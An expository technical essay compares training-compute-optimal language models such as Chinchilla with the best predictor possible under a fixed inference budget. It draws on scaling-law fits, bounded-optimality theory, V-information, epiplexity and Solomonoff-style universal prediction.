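# Compute-optimal training and the best predictor under a fixed inference budget

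## Two meanings of compute-optimal

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers use computation once to train it, and its users use more each time they run it, which is called inference. "Compute-optimal" nearly always refers to the training computation. It describes the model that predicts best among all those a developer could have trained with a given method and a given amount of training computation.

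The standard example is Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated that an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, was too large for its compute budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. With the same amount of computation, a network a quarter of that size could have been trained on more than four times as much text. The researchers tested this estimate by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

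Chinchilla is still not the best predictor that anyone could run with the same compute per prediction. The simplest improvement would be to train it further, which would almost certainly make its predictions better without changing its size or the compute it needs per prediction. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 smaller models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss of a 150-million-parameter model was still falling at the top of that range. DeepMind had good reason to stop where it did given its training budget, but the network could still have improved.

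"Optimal" can also mean the best program for a given amount of compute per prediction. A model that is optimal in the training sense can still fall well short of this.

### Loss and the cost of a token

Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The usual score is the loss, L, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e⁻², or about 13.5%. Lower is better, but even a perfect predictor has a loss equal to the entropy of the source, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable.

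Most of the compute depends on N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. In a transformer, the standard architecture, nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication by matrices of parameters, and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. One prediction therefore takes about 2N FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) adds a second term for attention, the step in which the model uses the preceding text. For a network of standard shape, that term is n/(12d) times 2N, where n is the context length in tokens and d is the width of the network. With a width of 4,096, it is about 2% of 2N at the paper's context of 1,024 tokens, and the paper leaves it out. At a million tokens it would be twenty times 2N, so the 2N estimate doesn't hold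 for very long contexts.

Training takes three times as much computation per token as prediction. The forward pass makes a prediction, and then a backward pass works out how each parameter should change. In every layer but the first, the backward pass needs two matrix products the size of the forward one, one to find the change to that layer's weights and one to carry the error to the layer below. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning, puts the ratio of backward to forward computation close to 2:1 for deep networks trained in large batches, and between 1:1 and 3:1 in general. With 2N FLOP for the forward pass, a 2:1 ratio gives 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with an operation-by-operation count for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the exact figure was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the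 approximation. For Chinchilla, the two rules give about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per predicted token.

Many current models are sparse, so each token uses only some of the parameters. N in both formulas then counts only these active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in lookup tables, of which 16 billion are active for each generated token and 8 billion for each prompt token. By the 2N rule, generating a token takes 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than a quarter of Chinchilla's figure, although the model stores more than ten times as many parameters. Looped models, by contrast, run the same layers several times, so each stored parameter counts once for every use. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore counts active parameters, which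 determine compute, separately from unique parameters, which determine storage.

### The two problems

Problem A starts from a training budget of C FLOP:

> minimise L(N, D) over N and D, subject to 6ND = C

Here L(N, D) is the loss from one fixed recipe: an architecture, a body of text, an optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and a schedule for how large the updates are. Hoffmann and colleagues solved the problem in several ways. The most direct was to fix a budget, train networks of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and find the lowest loss. They did this at nine budgets, and each time the loss fell and then rose as network size increased, because a small network lacks capacity and a very large one uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough tokens.

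Problem B starts from a budget of B per prediction:

> minimise the expected value of −ln p(next token | context) over all programs p whose cost per prediction is at most B

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| What the budget pays for | The whole training run, once | One prediction, each time |
| What the search covers | Pairs (N, D) within one recipe | Every program that fits the budget, with any architecture, weights or algorithm |
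| Cost of finding the program | This is the budget | Not counted |
| Solution | The training-compute-optimal model | The budget-optimal predictor |

Problem A searches only over model size and amount of data, so its answer depends on choices held fixed, such as the learning-rate schedule and the architecture. Two years before Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues would make both about 3.2 times larger. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which the earlier study had kept the same for every length of run. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by Hoffmann's rule finished with a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer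 and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with transformers and with xLSTM, a recurrent architecture that carries a fixed-size memory along the text. At every training budget compared, over almost five orders of magnitude, an xLSTM model had a lower loss than even the best-sized transformer.

Problem B has the opposite peculiarity: finding the program is free. Its solution might be a set of weights that no affordable search would ever turn up. That makes it a severe standard, and a poor guide to what a developer should do next quarter. But it is the right standard for the question of how good a predictor of a given running cost can be. (Formal theories of bounded optimality, which come next, study standards of this kind.)

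Sardana and colleagues address a problem that lies between A and B. They minimise 6ND + 2ND′ for a chosen level of loss, where D′ is the number of tokens the model will process during use. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same quality with 17% less total compute. Unlike Problem A, this objective includes inference compute. However, it still includes training compute, and the search covers only N and D within one recipe, so the resulting "inference-aware" optimum does not solve Problem B either.

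Setting the budget in Problem B to the inference compute per token of Problem A's solution lets us compare the two problems. For Chinchilla, Problem B is then to find the lowest loss that any program could achieve using at most 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

### Four gaps between a trained model and perfect prediction

The answer needs some bookkeeping. The scheme below is home-made for this comparison, though its parts have precedents. Take a trained model with N parameters and D training tokens, and let H be the entropy of the source, which is also the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor (the best predictor when computation is free). The model's excess loss, L(N, D) − H, is the sum of four gaps:

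1. The data gap is the loss that more data would remove at the same size. It runs from L(N, D) down to the loss the same network would approach if the same recipe continued on unlimited fresh text.
2. The weights gap runs from there to the loss of the best possible weights for that architecture and size. Training adjusts weights step by step and may never reach them, however much text it has.
3. The program gap runs from those best weights to the budget-optimal predictor, which costs no more to run but may work in a completely different way.
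4. The computation gap runs from the budget-optimal predictor to the Bayes-optimal one.

The intermediate losses cancel, so the sum is exact. None of the last three gaps can be negative, because the best weights are at least as good as any that training finds, a network with those weights is itself one of the programs within the budget, and the Bayes-optimal predictor is not limited by a budget. The data gap cannot be negative provided that training on more fresh text does not make the model worse. Only a larger inference budget can narrow the computation gap, but the other three can in principle be narrowed without more computation per token.

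Machine-learning theory has long used a coarser version. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) divides error into three parts: approximation error, because the chosen family of functions may not contain the ideal one; estimation error, because the sample is finite; and optimisation error, because the fitting stops early. Under a limit on computing time, fitting more accurately means using fewer examples or a simpler family. Hoffmann and colleagues derive their formula from a similar split into the entropy of text, an approximation term for the best transformer of size N, and a term for imperfect training. Their training term combines the data gap and the weights gap, and their approximation term combines the program gap and the computation gap. The approximation term therefore leaves open whether the best transformer of a given size falls short because it is a transformer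 or because no program using so little compute could do better.

How much of this does Problem A settle? Along the line 6ND = C, making the network 1% larger means giving up about 1% of the tokens. At the optimum the two changes are worth the same:

> N · ∂L/∂N = D · ∂L/∂D

If making a training-compute-optimal model slightly larger would still lower the loss, so would training it on slightly more data. Such a model therefore has an open data gap whenever size still helps, and that gap is part of what makes it optimal. Kaplan and colleagues had already concluded that it is efficient to train very large models and stop well before they converge.

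Problem A trades data against model size and does not measure the other three gaps. Researchers can estimate the data gap by training one network on more and more text and extrapolating. The remaining loss is the sum of the source's entropy and the weights, program and computation gaps. Further runs of the same recipe cannot separate these terms, because none of them contains better weights than the recipe finds, a different kind of program, or a perfect predictor. The same losses would be consistent with the transformer being close to the best program that uses the same inference compute, or far from it.

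Evidence has to come from outside the recipe. In a small, clean example, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026) started with a sparse transformer of about 9.9 billion parameters, 993 million of them active per token, and moved roughly a fifth of the inactive parameters into a table called Engram, which uses the last few tokens as a key to fetch stored vectors. Total parameters, active parameters and training compute stayed the same, and the loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109 nats.

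The budget-optimal predictor must be at least as good as the model with the table, so the original model's first three gaps add up to at least 0.0139 nats. This result doesn't determine how that sum divides among the three gaps. The table may make for a better program, or it may only make the same text easier to learn from. In general, a better model with the same inference budget gives a lower bound on how far the old one was from the best, but never an upper bound. If nobody has found an improvement, that may be because little room is left or because nobody has tried the right change.

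### Which cost to count

FLOP, memory and latency (the time a user waits) can rank the same models differently, because designs differ in how often they use each stored parameter and how much data they must move. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary transformer with one that reuses its layers and one that is sparse. The layer-sharing model looked good for its number of parameters but poor for its FLOP, while the sparse model showed the reverse. Recent looped models also look better on some measures than on others. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), looped models with 27–32% fewer parameters came within 0.001 to 0.008 nats of unlooped ones at equal training compute, which helps if storage is scarce. But adding loops to a network of fixed size raises both the FLOP per token and the memory needed for its cache, the stored results from earlier tokens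 (*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, 2026).

Latency follows neither count reliably. Beck and colleagues model the time for a step as the time taken by the slower of two processes, arithmetic and moving data in memory. When a model writes for a single user, the chip must read all the active weights for every token and does very little arithmetic with each, so reading usually takes longer. In the *MLSYSIM* (2026) simulator, 10% more memory bandwidth cuts the delay for an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip by 8.8%, while 10% more arithmetic speed doesn't reduce it. The number of bytes read doesn't fully determine latency either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured this kind of work on two Nvidia chips and found that the L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth and the much faster H100 only 27%. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language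 Models*, found that models of the same size can differ by a factor of 3.5 in latency.

FLOP per token is the default measure from here on because it does not depend on the hardware and most of the relevant experiments hold it fixed. Problem B also needs a limit on memory, because a FLOP limit alone would allow a table with one row for every possible context, each row holding the correct probabilities for the next token. Looking up a row takes no floating-point operations, so this program would be Bayes-optimal with zero FLOP, and the computation gap would vanish. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the 1,024-token contexts that Kaplan and colleagues used, the table would need about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ rows.

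Small versions of the table are already practical. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the active network at 568 million parameters and enlarged the lookup table about fortyfold, to some 13 billion additional parameters. The loss kept falling along a power law, with no added computation per token. Anyone who claims that two models have the same inference budget therefore has to hold memory as well as FLOP fixed, or say which one was allowed to grow.

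## Theory of the best predictor under a fixed inference budget

Computer scientists were studying problems like Problem B long before large language models existed. A solution is usually called a bounded-optimal program, and the standard definition comes from Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They objected to an older ideal, perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Computing which action to take requires time, so no physical machine meets that ideal outside trivial environments. They proposed to optimise over programs instead of actions.

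### The best program for a machine

Let f be an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility it earns in a set of environments E. Let M be a machine and L(M) the finite set of programs that run on it. Each program l, run on M, produces some agent function, whose value is V(l, M, E). The two standards are then:

> perfectly rational: the f with the highest V(f, E), among all functions
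>
> bounded-optimal: the l with the highest V(l, M, E), among the programs in L(M)

Most functions in the first search cannot be produced by any program on M, because the action has to be on time as well as right. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game could pick the best move, but it would lose on time in any tournament. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Because that set is finite, at least one of them has the best expected score against human grandmasters under tournament rules and so meets the standard, though Russell and Subramanian could not say which.

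For small problems they could find the best program. They simulated a mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives, at an unpredictable time. Slower neural networks read more accurately, but a sorter with only one network has a fixed running time and may not finish before the next letter comes. Running several networks, from quick to slow, usually gives the sorter some answer by then. At the most favorable arrival rate, the optimal sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network with the same computing resources, which is a small example of a program gap.

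The exact optimum can change with any small change in the machine, so they also define a looser standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

> V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E) for every other program l′

Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V\* is the worst-case value at that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster (or, in another version, given k times the memory). One construction has k = 4 if its parts are exactly optimal. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another, without knowing the real deadline. If a specialist program needs time t, the first stage with a deadline of at least t has a deadline below 2t, and all the stages up to and including that one take less than 4t in total.

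A constant like this is harmless in the theory of algorithms, but it matters a lot under a fixed inference budget. With k = 10, a program is guaranteed to do at least as well as any rival with a tenth of its compute, but it could do much worse than a rival with the same compute.

### Loss under a restriction

To turn an agent into a predictor, let the action be a set of probabilities for the next token and the utility be the log-probability of the token that actually comes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the resulting optimum directly. They start from a predictive family 𝒱, the set of functions that a predictor may use, and define the conditional 𝒱-entropy of an outcome Y given an observation X:

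> H𝒱(Y | X) = the infimum, over f in 𝒱, of E[−log f[x](y)]

In this formula, f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to y given x, and the infimum is the lowest value that members of the family reach or approach. If 𝒱 contains every program that fits an inference budget, H𝒱 is the answer to Problem B. If 𝒱 contains every function, H𝒱 is Shannon's conditional entropy, the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

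Adding functions to the family can never raise H𝒱, so we can define two of the gaps in the previous section as decreases in H𝒱. The program gap is how much H𝒱 falls when the family grows from transformers of a given size, with all possible weights, to all programs within the same inference budget. The computation gap is how much further it falls when computation is unlimited.

Xu and colleagues call the reduction in 𝒱-entropy due to X its 𝒱-information about Y:

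> I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | ∅) − H𝒱(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. Unlike Shannon's information, this quantity can increase when someone processes the data. An encrypted message contains everything the original contains, so with unlimited computation it is just as useful for predicting, say, the message's topic. For ordinary language-processing functions it is nearly useless until someone decrypts it.

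They also prove that 𝒱-information can be estimated from a finite sample, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows and increases with the flexibility of the family. The estimate requires finding the member of the family that predicts best on that sample, which is easy for linear functions but impractical for the family of all programs within a budget. The loss of any network a developer trains is therefore only an upper bound on H𝒱.

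### Parity and a lookup table

The best loss can depend sharply on the inference budget. Suppose a source produces 1,000 fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, followed by a parity bit that is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A predictor that reads only 999 of the flips does no better than chance on the parity bit, because the unread flip is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and determines the parity. Its loss on that bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, while a predictor that reads all 1,000 flips can reach a loss of zero.

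If reading a flip and updating the parity counts as one operation, a predictor limited to 999 operations does no better than one limited to zero, and one more operation reduces the loss to zero. The loss therefore doesn't show whether a predictor is getting close.

If the predictor can store one bit between predictions, it can keep a running parity and update it as each flip arrives, so one operation per bit is enough for perfect prediction. At that budget, the computation gap is zero if the predictor may keep earlier results and 0.693 nats if it may not. Real models do keep earlier results, a transformer in its cache and a recurrent network in its fixed-size memory. The definition of an inference budget therefore has to include what may be stored between predictions as well as how much arithmetic each prediction may use.

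The two predictors have nearly the same average loss. No predictor can do better than chance on the first 1,000 bits of each 1,001-bit cycle, so the perfect predictor averages 0.6925 nats per bit and the one that guesses averages 0.6931.

Memory can also replace computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token contexts. A table with one row for each context can hold the correct next-token probabilities, so that a prediction takes one lookup. At two bytes per probability, the table would take up about 12.5 million terabytes. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens could supply examples for at most about 1% of the rows.

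A limit on arithmetic alone would allow this table and any longer one, so Problem B needs a memory limit too. The memory limit also makes the number of possible programs finite, as in the chess example, so a best one exists.

### Adding the length of the program

Another way to exclude giant tables is to count the length of the program as part of its score. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do this to measure how much a learner with limited computation can get out of a dataset. Their Definition 8 picks out one program:

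> P\* = the P in 𝒫(T) with the smallest value of |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

- X is the data. In machine learning it stands for an entire dataset, not a single token.
- 𝒫(T) is the set of programs for a fixed universal Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that can run any program) that finish within T steps. Each must be able both to compute the probability of any given dataset and to generate random datasets with those probabilities.
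- |P| is the length of the program in bits.
- E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. It is the program's loss, added up over the whole dataset and measured in bits.

If two programs tie, P\* is the shorter one. The length of P\* is the *epiplexity* of the data, and its expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly, epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. Fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as possible.

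P\* does not solve Problem B, because Definition 8 counts program length as well as loss. Suppose a program is a billion bits longer than another and saves 900 million bits of loss over the dataset. If both fit the budget, the longer program is better under Problem B but worse under Definition 8. The time-bounded entropy is therefore an upper bound on the lowest expected loss in 𝒫(T), and sometimes a loose one. Program length can be large in practice. At 16 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 1.1 × 10¹² bits, or 0.8 bits per training token. The three-token table takes up 10²⁰ bits, millions of times more than a plain encoding of a trillion-token dataset.

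Finzi and colleagues shorten the program by encoding the training run that produces the weights instead of the weights themselves. Their simpler estimate of the program's length is the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. The program must repeat the training before it can predict, so the time limit becomes 6ND + 2N𝒟 ≤ T, where 𝒟 is the number of tokens in the dataset to be predicted. The left side is the sum of training and inference compute that Sardana and colleagues minimise.

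They consider it a weakness of 𝒱-entropy that it limits only inference, since finding the best member of the family might take unlimited data or training compute. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to measure what a real learner could extract from data. But Problem B puts no limit on the search for the best predictor, so limiting only inference is the right choice there.

One of their theorems shows how large the computation gap can get. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from true coin flips. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. If a generator stretches k bits to n, the Shannon entropy of its output is only k bits, because an unlimited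 predictor could try every seed. The time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time programs is nearly n bits, so almost all of their loss is computation gap. Better data, training or architecture would not remove this gap as long as the programs still run in polynomial time.

The best program can also differ considerably between budgets. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by one simple rule. A predictor with enough time can apply the rule repeatedly, but one with too little time does better to learn which patterns recur on the grid, how they move and what happens when they collide. A program that predicts this way is longer than the rule that generated the data, although Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect.

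### Averaging over every program

The definitions so far assume a known source. Solomonoff's theory of universal prediction, which dates from 1964, assumes only that some program generates the data. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe it as follows: feed fair coin flips to a universal Turing machine as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output starts with x. This gives

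> M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output starts with x

Comparing M for the two possible continuations gives a prediction for the next bit. M assigns more weight to shorter programs and excludes a program as soon as its output differs from the data.

If a program of p bits generates the sequence, the predictor is guaranteed to make at most about 1.4 times p wrong predictions over the sequence's infinite length, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a 1,000-bit program, that means at most about 1,400 mistakes. For random sources, the total expected squared error is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the source.

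No computer can calculate M, however. Solomonoff proved in 2003 that any predictor with this kind of guarantee must be incomputable, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports. This is because, for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor gets every bit wrong.

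Filan and colleagues apply the same trick, with time limits, to speed priors, which give less weight to slow programs. One of these priors makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. They show that no algorithm can compute this prior in polynomial time, and their own method takes doubly exponential time. This rules out a fast predictor that succeeds on *every* source of comparable speed, but Problem B only needs the best predictor for one source, so it may still be solvable.

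Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound that applies directly to limited computation. The predictor is a weighted average of all programs up to a certain length that run within fixed limits on time and memory. It starts with equal weight on every bit string of that length and shifts weight towards programs that have predicted well. Let q be any program in the set and C(q) the length in bits of its shortest version. Then, with both losses added up over the whole sequence and measured in bits,

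> expected loss of the average ≤ C(q) + expected loss of q

The proof takes a few lines. Bits after the end of a short program make no difference, so many strings encode the same program, and their combined starting weight is at least 2^(−C(q)). The average therefore gives the observed data at least 2^(−C(q)) times the probability that q gives. Taking −log₂ of both probabilities shows that the average's total loss is at most C(q) bits more than q's. Because C(q) is fixed, the limit on the excess per prediction shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If the best efficient program is a gigabyte long, or 8 × 10⁹ bits, the average excess over a trillion predictions is at most 0.008 bits per prediction.

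The comparison is with q, though, not with a perfect predictor, so if every fast program predicts badly, the average may too. Bushnaq thinks some problems probably have no efficient predictor, and admits not knowing why so many real problems have one.

The average also takes far too much compute to run. Running every program of up to l bits for t steps takes about 2^l × t steps per prediction, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes for an agent built this way. A 100-bit program is only about twelve characters long, but there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs, and one operation for each would take about two million times the compute that trained Chinchilla. A related design in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* adds a search through formal proofs, which runs only once but needs computation that grows exponentially with the length of the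 proofs.

So the average does not solve Problem B. It is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best program within the budget, but it exceeds that budget by a factor of about 2^l. A developer with unlimited computing power could instead run every program on a long sample of text and keep only the one with the lowest loss. That program would fit the budget, and Problem B does not limit the computing power used to find it.

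An approximation to such an average can have close to the ideal expected loss and still predict badly in some environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) treats trained language models as imperfect versions of Solomonoff induction, and considers a predictor whose total expected loss is within η bits of the ideal. Its extra error, averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, is also of order η. In a single environment, the extra error can be as large as η divided by that environment's weight, a quantity that grows exponentially with the length of the environment's shortest program.

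For example, their construction can start with an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. It then changes the predictor to give even odds for each of the next 10,485 bits after this opening. The expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits in total, but in an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor now does no better than chance on those 10,485 bits. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not whether training produces them.

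### Whether training finds it

Russell and Subramanian prove that learning can approach a bounded optimum in a simple setting. Their agent runs a sequence of decision rules, and a learning algorithm supplies one rule for each possible running time. If each rule is within ε of the best with its running time, and the algorithm's estimates of rule quality are accurate to within ε′, the assembled program is within ε + 2ε′ of the optimum. Algorithms that satisfy these conditions exist for some restricted languages of rules, but no comparable guarantee is known for gradient descent on a large transformer. Russell and Subramanian expected that optimal designs might be "rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in discovering them.

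Bushnaq's second bound is closer to neural networks because it replaces program length with volume in weight space. If a network predicts well and a fraction 2^(−C) of all weight settings behave almost exactly like it on every input, then averaging over all the settings adds at most about C bits to the total loss compared with using that network, plus a small tolerance for each prediction. This describes Bayesian learning, which weights each setting by how well it fits the data, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through the settings. It is also unproved that this average predicts about as well as the average over programs. Bushnaq suspects that it does not for arbitrary architectures, and tried unsuccessfully to prove that it does for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

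Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the set of programs to those that a given optimiser can reach with a given architecture. The best loss in that smaller set would be a much better guide to what developers can get from a recipe. If the optimiser may use unlimited data, the difference between that loss and the answer to Problem B would be the weights gap and the program gap combined. They do not calculate this difference, and doing so would be hard because it requires knowing the best loss that any program within the budget achieves.

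A variation on the parity example shows that the best predictor can be small and fast but hard to find with limited memory. Suppose the last bit is the parity of an unknown selection of the 1,000 flips. The best program needs only 1,000 bits to record which flips count and at most 1,000 operations to add them up. A learner with about a million bits of memory can find it by storing a little over a thousand examples as equations and solving them. But Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of flips needs exponentially many examples.

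## What fitted scaling laws say about models on the training frontier

The theory of bounded optimality defines the best predictor for an inference budget but gives no figures for real models. Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate part of the gap between real models and that predictor. A scaling law is an equation fitted to the losses of many trained models and used to predict the losses of new ones. The most widely used one has a separate term for the data gap, the loss due to limited training data. On the training frontier, this term is a constant fraction of the loss that scale can remove.

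### How 20 tokens per parameter became the rule

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into larger models. They based this on fits to transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, in which the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Developers followed the advice. Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models from the next two years, with 137 to 530 billion parameters, and four of them were trained on only 270 to 300 billion tokens.

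Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, in three ways: from the lowest loss any run reached at each amount of compute, from groups of runs with equal compute budgets, and from a formula fitted to all the final losses. The best size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. The first method gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion, which is where the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from. By the same estimate, a model as large as Gopher would be compute-optimal only with 17 times Gopher's compute budget.

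The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, and Chinchilla is at the upper end of that range. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and found three causes for the disagreement: how the earlier study counted the last layer's compute, the length of its learning-rate warmup, and optimiser settings not adjusted for model size. After correcting these, they got excellent agreement with Hoffmann's rule.

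### Why the data share is constant

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the fitted floor, the loss that remains when N and D both grow without limit. The reducible loss, L − E, is the sum of a size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β. With unlimited data at a fixed model size, only the data term would vanish, so it is the formula's estimate of the data gap. The size term contains the weights, program and computation gaps, except for any part of them that no amount of scale would remove, which is in E.

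Putting the formula into the earlier condition for the optimum, N · ∂L/∂N = D · ∂L/∂D, gives

> αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The data term is therefore α/β times the size term, and its share of the reducible loss is

> (B/D^β) / (A/N^α + B/D^β) = α/(α + β)

For compute-optimal models, the share of reducible loss caused by limited data does not depend on the training budget. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss without changing that share. Training the same network on more text would reduce the share towards zero without increasing the compute needed for each prediction.

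We can check the share of reducible loss that comes from limited data without fitting the formula. Combining the optimum condition with 6ND = C shows that the best amount of data grows as C^(α/(α+β)), and this exponent equals the share. Hoffmann's first two methods measured the exponent directly, at 0.50 and 0.51. Repeating the equal-budget experiment on two other datasets gave 0.50 for web pages and 0.47 for computer code. If the loss really is a sum of separate size and data terms, the share is about half on the frontier.

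### The smallest model that could match

The same condition determines how small a model could be and still reach a frontier model's loss. Suppose the frontier model has N parameters and the smaller one has n. With unlimited data the smaller model has no data term, but it keeps its size term, A/n^α, so at best that term equals the frontier model's whole reducible loss:

> A/n^α = A/N^α + B/D^β = ((α + β)/β) · A/N^α

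Solving for the ratio of sizes gives

> n/N = (β/(α + β))^(1/α)

This is also the same at every scale. De Vries's *Go smol or go home* calls this limit the critical model size and uses it to argue that most developers should spend some extra training compute to get a smaller model.

We need the constants to put numbers on both results, and the original ones were wrong. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's budget, although Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The original paper had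 also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes.

| | E | A | α | B | β | Data share | Smallest matching size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The original share is 0.55 with the rounded exponents in the published paper. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's other methods. The standard error on the refit's share is about 0.02. The smallest matching model has about a seventh of the frontier model's parameters with the refit and about a tenth with the original constants.

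For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the refit gives a size term of 0.081 nats and a data term of 0.075 nats. The best choice for the same training compute is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, so Chinchilla is almost exactly on the refitted frontier. Under the refit, a model would need at least about 10.7 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss, however much data it was trained on. A model of that size would use 2.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token at inference, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 × 10¹¹.

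A data gap of 0.075 nats may be enough to affect benchmark scores noticeably. With the same constants, Gopher has a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, so its predicted loss is only 0.026 nats above Chinchilla's. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, though the two models also differed in their optimiser and some details of their data.

Closing the gap takes an enormous amount of text. Ten times as many tokens would remove 57% of Chinchilla's data term, but removing 90% would take about 540 times as many, or 760 trillion tokens. Models close to the smallest matching size are just as impractical, as these figures from the refit show:

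| Size, as a share of the frontier model | Training tokens needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 times as many | 1.3 times as much |
| 30% | 8.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 70 times | 14 times |
| 15% | 67,000 times | 10,000 times |

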